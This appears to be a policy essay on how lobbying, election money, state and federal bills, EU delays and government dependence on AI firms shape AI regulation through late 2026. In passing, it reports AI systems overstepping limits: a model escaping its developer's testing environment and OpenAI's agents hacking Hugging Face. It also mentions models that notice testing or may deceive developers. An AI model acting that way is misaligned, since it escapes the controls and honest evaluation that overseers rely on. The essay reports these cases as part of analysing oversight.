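Lobbying can have a large effect on a few bills even if its average effect over many bills is small. emLab, an environmental research group in California, studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. emLab found that firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, and that lobbying overall cut the bill's chances of becoming law by 13 percentage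 points. It put the expected cost to society of that reduction at $60 billion, which implies that it valued the law at about $460 billion. It also found that legislators could improve such a bill's chances by choosing carefully which firms receive free permits.

A strict law on advanced AI would probably resemble Waxman–Markey more than Kang's typical energy bill, because a few firms would bear large costs. Both studies also look only at whether a bill passed, so they would miss lobbying that reduced a fine, narrowed a definition, or persuaded a legislator not to introduce a bill at all. *The Market for Political Influence* warns that after decades of research, economists still cannot credibly say what such influence costs the economy.

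### Attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI, so state legislatures have written their own. Many AI companies dislike following different rules in different states, and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override, or preempt, state laws.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Major technology companies supported the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

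| When | Attempt to override state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar ban in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order against state AI laws | It took effect but could not repeal any law |
| June 2026 | Three-year override in a draft bill | Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected |
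| July 2026 | Narrower override in the FRONTIER Act | Congress had not passed it by the November elections |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered burdensome. Both measures could discourage states from regulating AI even if no court sided with the government.

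The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* combined federal duties for developers of the most advanced models with a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop AI. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that it could override three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. Trahan's office said it would also override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

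### What the states passed

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, the milder disclosure law, which Anthropic supported. It also requires large developers to report serious incidents.

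New York also softened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier models in spring 2026, shortly before the federal draft appeared. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, voted in August 2025 to postpone its broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems before the law took effect.

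These fines are too small to change what is profitable. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If the state caught one violation in ten, a company that repeatedly broke New York's law would pay an average of $300,000 per violation, which is less than a single safety test might cost. The laws are more likely to work by giving investors, journalists and courts information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. A published safety plan also makes it easier to show that a company broke its own promises.

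### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties would vary with the developer's size. Developers would have to publish descriptions of their models, assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Franklin said the bill would cover only the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, which makes it hard to explain as a barrier to newcomers.

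Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the sponsors had narrowed the override of state laws and strengthened the auditing rules after feedback. AVERI has an interest in auditing, but the change shows that groups outside the industry can also get a bill rewritten.

The FRONTIER Act is one of many AI proposals. In October 2026 POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cited a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. One, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, deals with the tax breaks that states use to compete for data centres. Its title, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, suggests that it would begin by making the breaks public. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, argues that federal policy should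 stop subsidising projects that leave their costs to local communities.

### Company money and public opinion

POGO, a watchdog group, calculated from official disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Older technology companies still spend more individually. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months. In the first half of the year, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article in the Norwegian outlet digi.no citing the *Financial Times*. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by the nonprofit Issue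 One, counted $20 million in the first quarter for 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations.

Election spending is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law, found that before the 2026 elections AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. These groups had not spent all of it on candidates by the end of the elections. Using a public tracker, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that super PACs linked to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

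These sums are separate from the spending on AI-generated political advertisements described in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Most of that spending is unrelated to AI policy, because campaigns of all kinds use AI to make advertisements.

The industry's money also came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, whose main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic forbade the use of its donation for elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The side that wants light rules had more money, but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety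 group, exaggerated when he told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from the official filings is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the race doesn't show that industry money could elect an opponent of regulation or that the other side's money could elect an ally.

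Advertisements funded by AI super PACs often hid what the money was for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior", and neither slogan was related to AI.

Public opinion leans heavily towards more control of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. But people who agree that AI is moving too fast may still disagree about audits, liability or bans. Voters who worry about AI may also choose a candidate because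 of food prices, which leaves legislators freer to listen to lobbyists on the details.

### The November elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that they might hold 56 Senate seats. He thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races, so the result is weak evidence of a public choice about AI. Local ballots on data centres are more direct evidence. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, and Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) counts bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions.

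The industry's candidates did badly in close races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found just before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most Republicans backed by either camp lost in the close races that *Fortune* tallied, so how the party did overall probably mattered more than views on AI.

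Super PACs may influence legislators even when they do not change election results, because a legislator who fears an expensive campaign may drop a bill. The cryptocurrency industry used this method first. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates. White thinks this has weakened the fear on which the industry's leverage depends, and Hashim expects the same for AI.

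Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill in early 2027 that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president can still veto any bill. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the veto power as a reason to pass only light rules. He argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that such rules could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

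Investors reacted to the vote without waiting for a bill. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days that followed, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), published by Lawfare. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Lindblom would have recognised the fall in share prices as the market's automatic punishment. But share prices can fall for many reasons, and investment may not fall with them. Analysts told Revell that spending on AI would probably remain strong in 2027.

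### Lawsuits under existing law

States can also enforce existing laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

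Liability can change which features are profitable. If a feature earns a company $50 million a year and leads to $80 million in damages, the company has a reason to remove it. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, so lawsuits by state attorneys general also give the public a way to act without Congress. These lawsuits reached court while the federal bills were still pending.

The drawback is that courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, and only on the cases that lawyers bring. Casey Newton, whose column Newsroom America summarises, warns that Congress never passed meaningful rules for social media after 2016, so judges and juries became the industry's main regulators. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI. The threat of damages would also do little to prevent a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

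### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans, for example on social scoring and some manipulative systems, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

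The postponement concerns high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and education. Companies would have had to test these systems, keep records and arrange human oversight from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled this out, but the Commission proposed a delay in November. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

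The Commission also proposed to reduce paperwork for medium-sized companies and to drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. It justified the changes partly by noting that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and that several countries had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. Officials also wanted to make Europe more competitive, as the former central banker Mario Draghi had urged in a widely read 2024 report. The negotiators loosened the Act but also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

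Even after the changes, Europe's rules for the largest developers are much stricter than America's. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum in New York.

### Using the race with China

American officials who oppose AI regulation often appeal to competition with China. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump wrote in his December 2025 order that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Supporters of regulation use similar language. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI".

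Homann's reasoning, applied to states, implies that a country that regulates alone loses influence over how AI develops. The argument is serious when a rule is expensive to follow and the race is close, but it applies poorly to rules such as SB 53, which mostly require companies to publish plans they have already written.

Others argue that regulation helps a country to compete. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representative Trahan's office issued a press release that referred to a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. The office argued that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". If a security rule delayed each of its models by one month, an American company six months ahead of its Chinese rivals would still lead by five months. It would lose its whole lead at once if weak security let a rival steal its model's weights,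 the numbers that store what the model has learned. A company may spend too little on preventing such theft because its shareholders bear only part of the loss and the rest falls on the country.

China also constrains its own firms. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass security reviews before offering many generative AI services to the public, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but not from offering foreigners access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that companies have already made public would be exempt. Until the final list takes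 effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A government in the same race is thus willing to give up some of its companies' foreign business. The draft controls are probably meant mainly to keep valuable technology away from rivals, although the ministry also mentioned misuse, so they do not show that China protects the public from AI. Rivalry can make a government stricter with its firms as well as more lenient. The American order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June was also an export control.

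### Three explanations for weak rules

Where AI rules are weak, the cause may be industry influence, fear of foreign rivals or real disagreement about what the rule should be. The same company lobbyist often makes all three arguments, so it helps to look for cases where the explanations predict different outcomes.

Sales of advanced chips to China are a fairly good test of whether industry influence or fear of rivals drives policy. A government that mainly feared China would keep the best chips from it, while Nvidia wanted to sell them. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip there, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, the decision suggests that officials who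 cite China to oppose safety rules do not always put that rivalry ahead of a large company's interests.

The European postponement also fits poorly with fear of rivals in advanced AI. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software and kept its duties for the most capable models. If fear of rivals had been decisive, it would have done the opposite. European companies have more at stake in the high-risk rules, because many use such systems and few develop the most capable models. The missing standards were also a real problem, but they were already late in July 2025, when the Commission refused to postpone the rules. Pressure from companies and worried governments had grown by November, so industry influence and concern about Europe's general competitiveness probably both played a part.

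New York's changes to the RAISE Act look most like industry influence. The state has no foreign policy, and there is little sign that its voters wanted lower fines. Companies do benefit from similar reporting duties in New York and California, as Hochul could argue, but that does not explain why the maximum fine had to fall by 90%.

The June draft in Congress is the clearest case of real disagreement. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, and many of them had no product to protect. Some people who want strict rules prefer a single strong national law, while others trust the states to act sooner and correct their mistakes more easily. Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future also disagree, although both would have to follow the same law. Newsom's veto of California's first bill is harder to classify. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, but independent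 researchers shared his objection to judging models by size.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws limits how much industry influence can explain. Large companies wanted the ban, and its supporters invoked China, but almost no senators backed it when they had to vote on it separately. Lobbyists seem to have a harder time winning a proposal that voters and governors can easily understand than a change in the size of a fine. This agrees with Stigler's emphasis on uninformed consumers. Kang's study would miss influence over such details because it records whether bills pass, but not how lobbyists alter them.

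The next Congress offers another, imperfect test of how much fear of industry money has held back AI regulation. Fear of China and disagreement over the right rule will remain in January 2027, but legislators have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. If they then pass a stronger bill with audits, testing and substantial fines intact, fear of industry money will look like a larger part of the earlier obstacle. But a new majority also brings new opinions, so a stronger law alone could not show how much of the change came from the weaker super PACs.

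## Governments that rely on AI companies and AI-written rules

Even if Congress no longer feared the AI industry's campaign money, the government would still depend on AI companies. Governments buy the companies' models, and officials get most of their information about those models from the companies. Some agencies have also begun to use the companies' products to draft and repeal rules. A government may hesitate to regulate a supplier it cannot replace, may not know what it should regulate, or may adopt a rule that nobody in the agency has thought through.

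### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and made similar deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to press reports, Claude was for a time the only leading model on the military's classified networks. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". But Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

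In late February Hegseth gave Amodei a few days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems. Or it might compel the company to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said the deal respected the same two limits, although the contract also allowed all lawful uses.

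Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the risk lay in Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

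Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

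A state that can do this to one of the world's most valuable companies can clearly discipline a supplier. But the contract was worth about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's estimated value, so losing it was never going to change the company's mind. The label may cost Anthropic more, since some contractors will find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of one part of their business. Anthropic kept its limits but could not impose them on the state, because OpenAI was ready to take over the work, as a competitor was in Homann's Brazilian tender.

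Competition among suppliers therefore strengthened the government here, which is some comfort to anyone who worries about a state depending on one AI company. With a single supplier, the six-month phase-out might have taken years, and Hegseth would have had to bargain. But the same competition removed a check on the government. The two limits Anthropic wanted protect citizens, at home and on the battlefield, from what a state can do with obedient machines. Congress had not written either into law in the form Anthropic wanted, so the public's protection depended for a while on a company's terms of service. Friedman would have said that executives have no business deciding how a country fights, and he would have had a point. The remedy is a statute that binds the Pentagon whoever supplies the model, and some Democratic senators have proposed one.

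The appeals court's reasoning matters beyond this case because every developer that updates its model can influence that model. If that ability plus a public disagreement is enough to exclude a supplier, a company that wants government business has a reason to keep its objections to itself, and a government has a reason to prefer suppliers that never object.

Governments that depend on a technology may also become reluctant to reveal how it works. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, takes this point from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. Many large technology companies supply governments with surveillance and security tools, which gives those governments a reason to keep the tools secret, and trade-secret law also protects the companies from disclosure. Veitch also makes a much bolder claim, that autonomous AI escapes law altogether because an algorithm is not a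 legal person and sanctions cannot influence it. This doesn't follow, because the law can hold owners responsible, as it does with dangerous dogs, which are not legal persons either. The argument is stronger where nobody can identify an owner, for example when an agent runs on a decentralised network with its own funds.

### How officials learn what the models do

Officials can read the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. In the United States and Britain, government institutes test models that companies submit, mostly voluntarily. Lawmakers also call witnesses. In September 2026, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

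Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model misses a lot. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring, which no test of the model can reveal. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Evaluators have therefore asked to work inside the companies.

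METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a year of one person's time. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

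METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. Its main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

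Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its threshold. A legislator who read only the public version would not have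 known that the company's estimate was so close to the threshold.

The public still can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would not help anyone who wants the race to slow down. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on estimates of algorithmic progress and on bottlenecks, which a regulator would most need to know about. Redaction is not always so damaging. METR had assessed four companies in the spring, including Anthropic, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from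 noted exceptions, no redacted information had been important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Securities law produced a clearer public statement than the safety report did. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a company that misleads investors in its prospectus can be liable for their losses. Its filing warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November an amended filing said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The drafters of American securities law in the 1930s meant to protect people who buy shares. The benefit to everyone else was incidental and lasted only as long as Anthropic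 needed investors.

### Examiners with and without a statute

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. These terms are better than those for the November assessment, but Anthropic still regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so some of the same evidence might be withheld again.

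OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, including METR. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave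 Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

| | Federal bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | The company's commitment | A four-month agreement |
| Can the company limit what they see? | Not lawfully | Yes; it could decline requests in the autumn assessment | Yes, access covers agreed areas |
| What the public learns | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's conclusions, after redactions | Two reports, after redactions |
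| Power to order changes | Yes, backed by fines | None | None |

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the autumn assessment, one METR team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Companies, evaluators and regulators all recruit from the same small group of experts, and METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

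These objections are fair, and they make METR a poor substitute for a regulator, though not a useless one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Outside reviewers like METR have no power over the companies they review, but they can criticize them publicly, which bank examiners, who do have power over banks, can rarely do.

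Even the power of bank examiners guarantees less than the comparison suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had staff stationed at Wells Fargo during the years when employees opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. In its own 2017 review, the office admitted that it had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and had not acted in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not forced it to fix them. Access to information was not enough in either case, because someone with authority also has to be willing to use that authority against a company that is doing well.

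### Rules that start as a prompt

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump had set up. According to an internal presentation, the tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out roughly 100,000 that the law no longer required. At the housing department it had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. Staff could correct the results. One employee said the tool had made several errors, including misreading statutes and flagging wording that was correct.

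ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported that Department of Transportation officials planned to write rules with Google's Gemini, and that the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Staff at a demonstration heard that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's chief lawyer told a meeting that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones, and added, "We want good enough." Much of a regulation is boilerplate, and drafting it by hand adds little. But some employees were alarmed because the department's rules cover things like aircraft and gas pipelines, where an error in a definition can kill people.

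Speed can also weaken the legal checks on an agency. In the United States, an agency that makes or repeals a rule must give reasons and answer significant objections, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasons are poor. This process is deliberately slow, and it forces officials to find out what a rule does before abolishing it. If a model supplies the decision, the reasons and the replies to objections, the file may look complete even though nobody at the agency could defend it. An official can check a hundred sections a day for typing errors, but can hardly check at that pace whether each one still prevents the kind of accident it was written to prevent.

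Officials may not notice that AI wrote the text they approve. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was harmless, and his colleagues had read it and treated it like any other. Consultants' work can contain more serious problems that officials miss. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000, on the system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department had already published it when an academic, Christopher Rudge, spotted the errors.

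The Department of Transportation's use of Gemini to draft rules also creates a conflict of interest, because Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs robotaxis under the department's rules. Nobody has shown that Gemini's drafts favour Waymo, and a company would be foolish to bias them so crudely. But training could make a model slightly more likely to propose voluntary standards, for example, and that bias might affect thousands of drafts. Officials who had stopped writing first drafts themselves would have little to compare them with. The bias could also be harder to notice than lobbying, because officials know when they are dealing with lobbyists.

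### Comments from people who did not write them

Many governments must consult the public before they adopt a rule, and people were forging comments in these consultations before generative AI. When the Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

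Investigators used to rely on repeated wording as a clue to fake public comments, but language models can vary the wording. Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested this in 2019 with a much weaker model than today's. He submitted 1,001 generated comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. The website accepted every one, and they made up more than half of all the comments received. People he asked to tell them apart from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency, which set the generated comments aside.

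An email campaign may have changed a regulator's decision in June 2025. The air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board then rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The *Los Angeles Times* later traced the emails to a platform that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The regulator's staff had written to a small sample of the supposed senders, and some of the few who answered said they had sent nothing. Gas companies and property owners had also fought the rules openly, so the emails may not have been decisive. Nobody knows how many of the emails came from people who opposed the rules and welcomed the help.

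If an official needs ten minutes for each email, 20,000 emails take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. Identical emails would not create this burden, because an official can read one and count the rest. Comments that each raise a slightly different plausible objection are a much greater burden on an American agency, which has to answer the significant ones.

Governments can also use AI to read public responses. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses into themes, and used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. The government reported that the results agreed closely with those of human readers, though it was evaluating its own tool. Consult helps with large numbers of responses, but it doesn't check whether they are authentic,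 so its summaries would include forged ones.

Reports like these show that something can happen and roughly how, but they provide little evidence of how often. Journalists hear about errors from unhappy staff, ministries announce successes, and competent forgeries appear in neither kind of report. A rise in the number of stories could reflect more use of AI, more reporters looking for it, or both. Inventories are a better guide to the trend. The US Government Accountability Office found that eleven agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. However, agencies choose what to recognise as AI, and the totals count a tool that drafts emails the same as one that drafts regulations.

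### Cheaper inspection

The best evidence that AI helps governments comes from enforcement, where officials can often check a prediction in person. In France, property tax depends partly on whether a house has a swimming pool, which owners are supposed to declare. The tax office trained software to find pools in aerial photographs. In a trial in nine of the country's departments, it found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. Early versions mistook solar panels for pools, so officials had to check the matches before sending bills.

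Researchers have reached similar results for pollution. North Carolina's regulator had no complete list of the state's large poultry farms, and Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho of Stanford (2019) used satellite images to find 15% more of them than people had found by hand. Miyuki Hino and colleagues (2018) estimated that American regulators could detect about seven times as many violations of the Clean Water Act if a model chose which facilities they inspected. They calculated this from past records, and facilities would presumably adapt once they understood how the model chose. Still, the effect on incentives could be large. In the earlier permit example, catching seven in ten hidden tonnes instead of one in ten would cut the fine needed to deter cheating from €200 a tonne to about €30.

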